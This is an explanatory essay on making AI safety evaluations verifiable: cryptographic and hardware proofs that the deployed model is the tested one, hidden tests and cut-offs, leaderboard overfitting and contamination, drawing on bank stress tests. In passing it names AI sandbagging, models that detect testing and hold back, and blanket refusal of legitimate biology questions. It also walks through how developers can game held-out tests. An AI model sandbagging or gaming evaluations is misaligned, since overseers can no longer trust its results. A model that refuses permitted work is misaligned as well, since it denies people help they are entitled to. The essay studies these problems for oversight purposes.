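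The developer and auditor could run the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, which would make the score more reliable but weaken secrecy. Suppose they use three systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. All three would be flawed only 0.1% of the time, so a false score would be very unlikely to appear on all of them. But at least one would be flawed about 27% of the time, and a single flawed system could leak the weights or the test.

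*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different arrangement for parties that cannot agree on a chip they both trust. Powerful, ordinary hardware inside a guarded facility would rerun some of the computation, while very simple devices would handle the security-critical steps. Confidential data would never leave the building. Guards and inspectors would still have to check that the equipment was wired correctly.

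### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object a country plans to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country will not let them see its design. One approach is an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such devices are hard to certify and authenticate. A TEE raises a similar difficulty, since it also processes the secret and both sides must trust it.

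*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes an alternative that never records the secret. Inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each one and counting how many reach an array of detectors. Beforehand, the host country secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the expected image. If a genuine warhead would add 3,000 counts at some point and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads 2,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake would leave some totals too high or too low.

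The host could cheat by preparing a different negative to match the fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which array to use on which object, so half the time the doctored array is used on the reference warhead, which reveals the cheating. After five rounds, a cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. Glaser (2015) puts the confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A later team demonstrated the method on laboratory objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

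The protocol proves that two objects match, so the inspectors still need a reason to believe the reference is a real warhead. Similarly, a proof that an AI company's public model matches the tested one is only as useful as the test.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer could test one model and release another, perhaps by mistake. To check for this, outsiders need to link the test and the public service to the same commitment. The developer commits to the weights before the test. The test result refers to that commitment, as does a proof or signed statement attached to replies to users. FlashProve could provide this link using zero-knowledge proofs, and the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design does so using hardware.

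The developer only has to prove a random sample of its replies. If it secretly used another model for 1% of requests, an outsider who demanded proofs for 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The developer must send each reply before learning whether that reply will be checked. Otherwise, it could substitute the other model only on unchecked requests. If it had to prove one request in 1,000 at 94 times the normal GPU time, its total GPU time would rise by about 9%.

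Weaker checks need much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker needs a copy of the model, so this would suit an auditor with access to the weights. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the internal calculations and then opens a small sample. It creates each opening in a fraction of a millisecond, but the openings include some of the weights, and a sample can miss a small change.

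Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable, in which Anthropic described a classifier that detects when someone is using the model for "frontier LLM development". Anthropic would then silently make the model perform worse. A test of whether a model can automate AI research looks much like that kind of use, so an evaluator who used the public service might measure the degraded version even though the hash of the weights matched.

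The commitment should therefore also cover the filters, hidden instructions, tools and settings around the model. Companies change these often, and after each change the deployed system would no longer match the commitment. The developer would then have to repeat the test or explain to an auditor why the change made no difference.

### A valid proof of a bad test

Like an audit, a proof can confirm a score without showing that the cut-off is sensible. If a developer committed to a threshold of 95% on a test where 50% already indicates serious danger, it could validly prove that a model scoring 80% was below the threshold.

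The same is true of elicitation. A developer could allow one attempt per task instead of ten, get a much lower score and produce a valid proof of that score. If a model fails tasks on purpose, the proof will correctly show that it gave those wrong answers.

A committed test plan should therefore also list the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. An auditor who later opened it would still have to judge whether a determined attacker would elicit more capability from the model than the tests did.

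## Tests and cut-offs hidden from the developer

Even if a developer can prove that its model passed a test, it may have prepared the model for that particular test. An outside evaluator or a regulator can make this harder by keeping part of the test secret from the developer. But a developer that doesn't know what the test covers may not know what to fix, so secrecy can also weaken safeguards.

### Ten risk areas and three tests

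In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear studies this trade-off for school exams by comparing them with speed checks. In his example, police can watch only some of the roads. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the expected fine is high enough, and speed everywhere when it is not.

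The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a model could be dangerous in ten areas, and a regulator can test only three. The developer pays a penalty of 10 for each tested area where its model fails, and wants only to minimize its costs.

| Cost of fixing one area | If the regulator announces the three areas | If it picks three at random and keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The developer fixes those three | The developer fixes all ten |
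| 4 | The developer fixes those three | The developer fixes none |

When the regulator announces which areas it will test, each fix in those areas avoids a guaranteed penalty of 10, so it is worth making whether it costs 2 or 4. When the areas are secret, each has a 0.3 probability of being tested, so the expected penalty for leaving it unfixed is 3. A fix is then worth making if it costs 2 but not if it costs 4. Compared with an announcement, secrecy therefore leads to seven more fixes at the lower cost and three fewer at the higher cost.

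The regulator can improve its chances by raising the penalty or testing more areas. With a penalty of 14, the expected penalty rises to 4.2, and the developer fixes all ten areas even at a cost of 4. Testing five areas instead of three has the same effect.

In practice, some fixes cost more than others. Suppose six areas cost 2 each to fix and four cost 4 each. If the regulator announces which three areas it will test, the developer still fixes only those three. If it draws the three in secret with equal odds, the developer fixes the six cheap ones. The regulator could do better by announcing unequal odds and keeping only the draw secret. If it tests each cheap area with a probability of 22% and each expensive one with a probability of 42%, it still runs three tests on average. The expected penalties are now 2.2 and 4.2, so the developer fixes all ten areas. To set these odds, the regulator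 has to know which fixes are expensive, and developers have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools. He argues that incentives should be concentrated on students who find learning hard, so they should know exactly what the exam requires. A vaguer standard works better for abler students. For AI, this suggests that a regulator should probably announce that it will inspect expensive measures, such as protecting a model's weights against well-funded thieves, and keep secret the details of its checks on cheaper ones.

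Secrecy works only if the expected penalty is large enough, and an evaluator that can only publish a critical report may not be able to make it so. The developer must also know the list of ten areas, because it has no reason to work on an area if it doesn't know the regulator cares about it.

### Hiding the cut-off

A regulator can hide the test questions and publish everything else, as most exam boards do. The developer then knows which subjects the test covers and the score needed to pass. If the questions are a fair sample of each subject, the only reliable way to pass is to get better at the whole subject.

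Hiding the cut-off works differently, because it can give the developer a reason to improve beyond what the regulator requires. Suppose a regulator attacks a model's safeguards with harmful requests and 15% of them succeed. The developer will pay a penalty of 10 if the success rate is still above the regulator's limit at the final test, and each percentage point of improvement costs it 0.5. If the regulator publishes a limit of 10%, the developer spends 2.5 to reach 10% and stops. If the developer knows only that the limit is between 5% and 15%, with every value equally likely, each point of improvement cuts its chance of failing by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1. It therefore continues to 5%, which gives the regulator a buffer of five points if the actual limit is 10%.

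The result reverses if each point of improvement costs 1.5. With a published limit of 10%, the developer pays 7.5 to avoid the penalty of 10. With a hidden limit, each point is still worth only 1, less than it costs, so the developer makes no improvements and accepts that it will fail. As in Lazear's case, hiding the limit leads to more improvement when improvement is cheap and less when it is expensive.

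A hidden cut-off also stops a developer from aiming just below it. If a developer knows that 50% on a cyber test triggers expensive safeguards, it may stop looking for better elicitation methods once the score reaches 48%. This benefit exists only where somebody else sets the cut-off, and at present developers set most of their own.

If the cut-off is hidden, a developer can't find out what the regulator requires of it. It can't budget for compliance or argue that the cut-off is unreasonable, and it would have trouble showing that the regulator had applied a stricter cut-off to it than to a rival. The regulator could reduce the last problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its cut-off before the tests, just as a developer can.

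Hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) studies people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan, from a rule they can't see. They guess the rule from past decisions and adjust their behaviour to fit the guess. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public.

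In an AI version, suppose a model is safe enough if it would score at least 50 without special preparation, and preparation can add up to 10 points. A regulator that publishes its rule can allow for this by setting the pass mark at 60, which all the safe models can reach and none of the unsafe ones can. If the regulator hides this mark and developers guess that it is 57, those with models between 50 and 57 prepare them just enough to reach 57, and those with models between 57 and 60 do nothing. All these models fail although they are safe. If developers guess 63, those with models between 50 and 53 think they have no chance, so they don't prepare and their models also fail.

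According to Ghalme and colleagues, publishing the rule is more accurate if secrecy would change the outcome in a share of cases more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule gets 3% of cases wrong and secrecy changes the outcome in 10%. Secrecy can correct errors in at most 3 of those 10 percentage points, so at least 7 are new errors, and the error rate rises from 3% to at least 7%.

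This measure treats failing a safe model and passing an unsafe one as equally bad, which a safety regulator might not. In the example with the pass mark of 60, every error was a safe model that failed. A regulator worried about mass harm might accept many such errors. But each one delays a useful product, and developers that often see safe models fail will have less reason to believe that the next model to fail is unsafe. Secrecy may also favour large developers, since a developer that has taken twenty tests can estimate the hidden rule better than one taking its first.

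### How feedback gives a test away

A developer can learn about the items of a held-out test from its scores, even if nobody steals the items. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts, half of them harmful, and scores a filter by the share that it labels correctly. A developer submits 100 filters that label prompts at random, though each always gives the same prompt the same label. By luck, some score 51% or 52% and others 48% or 49%. The developer reverses the labels of every filter that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined filter will score about 60% on the secret prompts but still 50% on new ones.

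If the developer submits 400 filters, the combined one will score about 69%, even though the developer has not seen any of the prompts. The inflation grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of filters to prompts, until the score approaches the maximum. Submitting four times as many filters nearly doubled the inflation, from 10 points to 19. To keep it at 10 points, the evaluator would need about 4,000 prompts.

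Merely picking the best result is less harmful. The best of 100 random filters would score about 54%, and the best of 400 about 55%. But developers do pick the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

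A developer can fit a model to the test without intending to cheat. An engineer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it is doing this, though less efficiently than the developer with the random filters. A pass or fail verdict reveals less than a score, but a developer who can request unlimited verdicts can also use them to fit the model to the test.

### Rationing the feedback

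The simplest remedy is to use new items for every model. This is expensive when experts have to write the items, so computer scientists have looked for ways to reuse a test safely.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout. It needs two sets of items of the same kind, one that the developer can study freely and one hidden. When the developer asks for a score, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it reports the score on the open set, which the developer could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

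Suppose the threshold is about 3 points and a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in the open set. If it refuses 79% in the hidden set, the evaluator reports 80%, and the developer learns only that the two rates are close. If it refuses 70%, the evaluator reports a figure such as 69% or 71%, and the developer knows that it has been fitting the model to the open set. Because the evaluator reveals so little, it can answer a very large number of queries. The number of hidden items it needs grows with the budget, but only logarithmically with the total number of queries.

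Thresholdout's guarantee can be too loose to support a close verdict. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a formula that bounds the error in Thresholdout's answers. For 95% confidence, the bound is at least 4.5 times the threshold, however many hidden items there are. With a threshold of 3 points, the evaluator can't guarantee an error below about 13 points. Actual errors would usually be much smaller, but a regulator could not rely on the guarantee to defend its verdict on a model 6 points from the cut-off.

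In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a different algorithm for machine-learning competitions. Organisers often limited how many entries a team could submit and rounded the scores, with little theory to guide them. The Ladder shows each team only its best score so far, and updates that score only when a new entry beats it by a set margin. If the displayed score is 80% and the margin is 1 point, an entry that scores 80.6% leaves it at 80%, while one that scores 82% raises it to 82%. The random filters in the earlier example would mostly produce no visible change, so the developer would not know which ones to reverse.

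Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder withstands practical attacks and works well on real entries from a competition hosted on the website Kaggle. Its guaranteed maximum error grows only slowly with the number of entries. But the error also shrinks slowly as test items are added, roughly with the cube root of their number, so halving it takes about eight times as many items.

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator knows who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a developer with ten accounts would force the evaluator to write ten times as many items. An AI developer could get extra accounts through subsidiaries or business partners, so an evaluator should count queries by model family rather than by customer.

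Another drawback of the Ladder for tracking safety is that it displays only the best result so far, so it never shows a decline. If a developer's first model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its second refuses 85%, the display stays at 95%. This is harmless in a competition, where only the best entry matters, but misleading when the public is using the second model. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development and then run a single final test on previously unused items.

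### Private tests in practice

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a clear example of a test with hidden items and public rules. It measures how well a system resists prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in twelve categories, from violent crime to weapons of mass destruction (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, *AILuminate*, 2025). Developers can prepare with a practice set, but MLCommons scores the system on hidden prompts and publishes one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

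The cut-offs between the grades are public. Most compare a system's rate of bad responses with a reference system's. For example, a system is Good if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and Very Good if its rate is less than half. If the reference rate is 2%, a developer that cuts its system's rate from 2.9% to 1.1% has removed more than half of the bad responses, but the grade is still Good. Broad grades hide real progress, but they also give a developer little information for fitting its model to the hidden prompts.

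AILuminate's first version uses single prompts rather than long conversations, so a good grade is weak evidence that a system would withstand a patient attacker. The benchmark measures everyday product safety more than the extreme abilities that safety frameworks cover. Staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, alongside academics and an official of the EU's AI Office. Their involvement probably helped the industry accept the benchmark, but the prompts stay hidden from the developers only if MLCommons withholds them from its contributors at those companies.

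Government institutes also keep tests private. The UK AI Security Institute has publicly released its testing software, Inspect, but keeps details of its methods confidential, citing the risk of manipulation. An institute can give the same private test to models from several companies, which makes its comparisons more useful than those a developer makes with its own test.

Running a hidden test can reveal it to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, someone at the company could read the prompts in the logs. The evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, or can run the test on protected hardware. Even if an honest developer makes that promise, the evaluator should assume that test items become less secret with each use.

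Test items can also reach a model through its training data (contamination). Public tests are especially exposed because people copy and discuss them online. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this by writing more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap, so public tests are not always compromised, but the researchers needed new problems to find this out.

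A test can also be less secret than readers assume. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI had developed and kept unpublished. Readers took the score as a result on a test that OpenAI had never seen. The following month, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them.

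The effect of contamination on a safety verdict depends on the type of test. A model that has memorised the harmful prompts in a test of safeguards will refuse them and look safer than it is, while a model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities will look more dangerous than it is. A developer has little reason to want the second result, but could game a capability test by training the model to refuse or forget the specific material it covers. Hidden test items protect against both memorisation and this targeted training, but not against a model that recognises it is being tested and holds back.

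### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The stress testing of large American banks is the fullest precedent for a regulator hiding a test from the firms it regulates. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, designs a hypothetical severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. The first test, during the financial crisis in 2009, covered 19 institutions, and regulators required 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion.

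Since 2020, the result has directly determined how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12% to a low of 9% in the imaginary recession, and the bank plans to pay a year's dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. It would then need a "stress capital buffer" of 3.5% on top of its other requirements. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that is $35 billion. If a change in the Fed's models reduced the projected low to 8.5%, the bank would need $5 billion more.

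Before each stress test, the Fed told banks what the hypothetical recession would look like, and it published each bank's result. It kept secret the models it used to estimate losses in that recession. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that until 2018 the Fed described these models only in broad terms. From 2019 it disclosed some equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it did not reveal the models in full.

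Michael Barr, a Fed governor who formerly led its bank supervision, argues for this partial secrecy in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Banks could find the assets whose risks the models underestimate and buy more of them, which would lower their capital requirements without much reduction in risk. If many banks bought the same assets, the financial system would become more fragile. Banks might also invest less in their own risk management once they could predict the Fed's results.

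Barr's best evidence is that in the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But he points out that they offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive once a recession was under way.

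This shows that firms will game a test when a lot of money depends on it. The banks did so even though the Fed's models were still partly secret, because knowing the general shape of the recession was enough. Supervisors dealt with the hedges after noticing them. Developers could likewise game an AI evaluation that hides its prompts but always tests the same few kinds of attack.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse the trade-off mathematically. In their model, revealing the test leads to gaming, but hiding it can make banks avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can correct this excessive caution by making the test easier. Even then, some disclosure may be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would not be very costly.

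AI developers could respond to a hidden test with the same excessive caution. A developer that doesn't know which biology questions an evaluator will ask could train its model to refuse nearly all biology questions, including those from doctors and vaccine researchers. By Leitner and Williams' reasoning, the evaluator could keep the questions secret and tolerate more borderline answers. Tolerating such answers would be harder to justify for AI than for banks if a single bad answer could contribute to mass harm.

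### How the Fed came to publish its models

The banks objected that the secret models led to unpredictable requirements, and Hintze (2026) reports their complaint that the results were volatile and sometimes unjustified. In December 2024, the banks' trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment.

In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec also makes a case for openness that doesn't depend on the banks' interests. He argues that secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking whether the stress-test models are accurate. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models and a lack of transparency could lead banks to misallocate their resources. His objection applies to any hidden AI test, since outsiders can't check its questions.

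The Federal Reserve largely gave way to calls for disclosure. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It argued that banks that understood their requirements could plan better and might lend more.

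Barr, who voted against an earlier part of these reforms, predicted that banks would object to models that overestimate their losses and keep quiet about those that underestimate them, so the models could become weaker with each round of public comment. He also predicted that the Fed would take longer to update the models. He pointed out that before the financial crisis, the official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had become formulaic and failed to capture growing risks.

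The reforms soon delayed updates to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because the buffers would not reflect the banks' latest risks. The Fed still ran a stress test in 2026, but the result would not change how much capital banks had to hold.

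The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr again dissented, warning that the test would lose its credibility. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes it harder for a bank to prepare for one particular crisis, even though the models are public.

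From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about 50%. Averaging alone could account for roughly that reduction. The average changes each year by half the difference between results two years apart, so the typical swing halves if results vary independently around a stable level.

Nobody can yet know whether openness has weakened the tests. The Fed expects no material change in the total capital that banks must hold, but the first test to use the newly approved models will take place in 2027, and gaming could take years to appear.

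Barr had suggested, as an alternative, that the Fed stop using stress tests to set capital requirements. Published regulations would set somewhat higher fixed buffers, and the Fed could keep its models secret and change them quickly. An AI regulator could similarly base its mandatory safeguards on a simple public rule and use hidden tests to check whether the rule is still adequate. Developers would have less to gain from gaming the hidden test, but it would also give them less reason to improve, since secrecy works because of the penalty in Lazear's model. The rule would also be less tailored to each company, a drawback Barr concedes in his own proposal.

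### Where banks are a poor comparison

A bank can't refuse the Fed's test, whereas most AI evaluators still need the developer's permission to run theirs. The Fed also runs the test's models itself, using detailed data on banks' loans, so it can keep those models hidden more easily than an evaluator working on a developer's computers can hide its tests.

The Fed can also compare its models with losses from past recessions, and both the losses and the buffers are measured in dollars. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes for calculating how much risk a given score on a biology test represents. An error in a hidden AI test could therefore go undetected for longer, which makes Kupiec's objection more serious for AI than for banks.

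Averaging would be a bad idea for AI capabilities, which tend to rise rather than fluctuate around a stable level. In the earlier example, the last two of the three models scored 31% and 44% against a cut-off of 50%. Their average is 37.5%, which would make the safety margin look about twice as large as it is. The Fed's timetable would not suit AI either, because a developer can release several models in the time it takes to propose a change to a test, collect comments and adopt it.

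Finally, the Fed could publish its models without helping an attacker, whereas a biological test may contain questions and answers that would help one. An AI evaluator therefore has a reason to hide some items even if no developer would game them. The cut-off and scoring rules usually contain nothing dangerous, so an evaluator that hides them from developers has to justify doing so by the risk of gaming alone.

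## What to publish and what to withhold

Developers keep evaluation details from the public mainly because publishing them could help attackers, give away trade secrets, harm national security or expose the company to legal claims. A reason that justifies withholding one of the five items behind a verdict (test items, scoring method, cut-off, result and decision rule) often doesn't justify withholding the others. For example, a question about modifying a virus may be too dangerous to publish, but a rule that a score of 50% triggers stronger safeguards reveals no biological information.

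### What each reason for secrecy covers

The case for withholding is strongest for test items, because a detailed laboratory question can teach an attacker something, and a correct answer can teach more. But this depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum lists LAB-Bench and WMDP among the biology tests that developers commonly use. Most of the questions in these tests are already public, so withholding them would not protect anyone.

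Publishing parts of the scoring method can also be dangerous. If a tester finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, attackers could copy it, but they would gain little from knowing the time limit or the number of attempts. A result can attract attackers by showing that a model would be useful to them, especially if the developer breaks the score down by the steps of an attack. An overall score reveals less, and once a model is on sale, attackers can try it themselves.

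Publishing an evaluation's cut-off rarely helps an attacker, who does not have to take the test. It could help if the cut-off identified a specific step that experts consider the main obstacle to making a weapon. Developers should, however, keep the triggers in their monitoring systems secret. If a company reviews an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker who knows this will stop after four. This reason for secrecy does not apply to evaluation cut-offs.

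The industry has already published some of its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a core biosafety threshold that its member companies were beginning to agree on. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that Anthropic has also published details of the thresholds it used for individual biology and chemistry tests. These companies evidently did not consider such thresholds too dangerous to publish.

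Trade secrecy mainly protects the scoring method and some of the results. A team may spend months learning how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same prompts and tools in its products. Results for an unreleased model show how far ahead a company is, but rivals can measure most of a released model's abilities themselves. Knowing that a competitor's cut-off is 50% does not help a rival build a better product. Google's alert threshold is a partial exception, because rivals could infer from it roughly how fast Google expects its models to improve.

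National security can justify withholding any of the five items, but only in narrow cases. A government may contribute classified questions, and a foreign intelligence service could use detailed results to identify the model most worth stealing. Even a cut-off could be sensitive if officials derived it from intelligence about what a particular group can do. Developers are badly placed to judge national security claims, so a government official should confirm them. A reviewer with a security clearance could still check the verdict.

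Unlike other reasons for secrecy, limiting legal exposure protects only the company. An exact published cut-off is easier to enforce than a vague promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) concede that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that this exposure "reflects the accountability that Frameworks are intended to provide". Their argument is convincing for cut-offs and decision rules, but weaker for internal memos in which staff speculate about what might go wrong, because fear of lawsuits could stop people from writing them.

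### What outsiders can do with published numbers

If developers publish enough detail, outsiders can challenge a badly chosen test or cut-off. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google's comparison showed that the model had improved, but not that it had roughly reached expert level. If Google had also published its cut-offs, readers could have asked whether those cut-offs were above or below expert level.

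Outsiders can also compare developers if the developers report the same things. All three companies in this study used some version of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline.

Publication also helps outsiders notice when a company changes its rules. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July, with cyber abilities that exceeded the draft thresholds, and in August published a final framework that omitted those thresholds. The change may have had a good explanation, but critics could ask for one only because xAI had published the draft. Similarly, Google DeepMind once illustrated "substantially accelerating" AI research with a doubling of the rate from 2020 to 2024, and later replaced this with an unspecified "historical"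 rate.

A cut-off also reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer tests novices on a dangerous procedure and sets its cut-off at a 10-percentage-point rise in the share who succeed with the model's help. If 40 people a year attempted the procedure in earnest, a model just below the cut-off could help almost four more of them succeed. Scientists can estimate that number, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. Most of the victims would be members of the public, who can't object to a level of risk they don't know about.

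*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen as a warning about misleading safety evidence. Volkswagen knew the procedure for the official emissions test, so it could program its diesel cars to recognise the test and pollute less during it. The emissions limit was also public, so when independent researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, they could show that the cars were far above it. Regulators could have made the cheating harder by keeping the test procedure secret while still publishing the limit, which helped researchers expose it.

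### When published numbers do harm

Publishing numbers can encourage gaming. This is a good reason to hide test items, but not a cut-off that the developer set itself, because the developer already knows it. Other companies could still react to the number. A developer with a cut-off of 50% might relax it to 60% after learning that a rival uses 60%, but publication could also embarrass the rival into tightening its own. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be stronger.

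Numbers can also mislead people who lack context. OpenAI tested its o3 model and the earlier o1 on the virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so few readers could have known that the easier version might no longer distinguish between good models.

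More detail would have helped in this case, as it usually does. A developer can publish human experts' score, the score expected from guessing, and the uncertainty in its own result. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40% on a test with five options per question, which makes the model look much better than it is.

The effect on candour is harder to fix. If a company has to publish every worrying result, its staff may run fewer tests or choose tests that the model is likely to pass. Aviation has a similar problem with human error, so pilots in the United States can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly.

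AI developers also need to be able to criticize their own work frankly. Anthropic gave METR an internal critique of its first sabotage report, and the critics might have been more guarded if they had expected it to be published. But a developer can keep such a critique confidential and still publish an evaluation's cut-off and score.

### How much developers publish now

Developers tend to publish results more readily than the information people need to interpret them. Reed and colleagues examined the chemical and biological tests in three unusually detailed model reports from spring 2025, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of their 23 criteria. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

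The study covers only three reports, and all its authors helped write the standard they applied. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

Some developers publish results without setting a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported scores on public cyber tests and also used 23 private challenges, although its policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Readers could compare the scores of successive models, but no score would have triggered stronger safeguards under the policy.

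Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI studied what companies promise rather than what they report. They scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. The table shows the overall scores and those for risk analysis, which includes thresholds and acceptable risk.

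| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

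A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may not yet have good methods for risk analysis, whereas in governance it could adopt practices that banks and airlines have used for decades.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving numerical capability thresholds. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

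Many companies also promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, and they tend to be vaguest about the most dangerous models. OpenAI did this with its Critical level, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, defined its safeguards against misuse for three of its capability levels but not for the fourth and highest. Deferring the details may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But it means outsiders can't judge whether a company is prepared until the dangerous model exists, when delay has become expensive for the company.

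There are reasons to be cautious about some of the scores. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. A one-point gap, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, is too small to matter when the scoring depends partly on judgment.

Broader indices also suggest that companies disclose too little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies often disclosed evaluations of capabilities and risks, but were less open about their methods and about whether their training data included test material. The average also depends on which companies and questions are included, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive.

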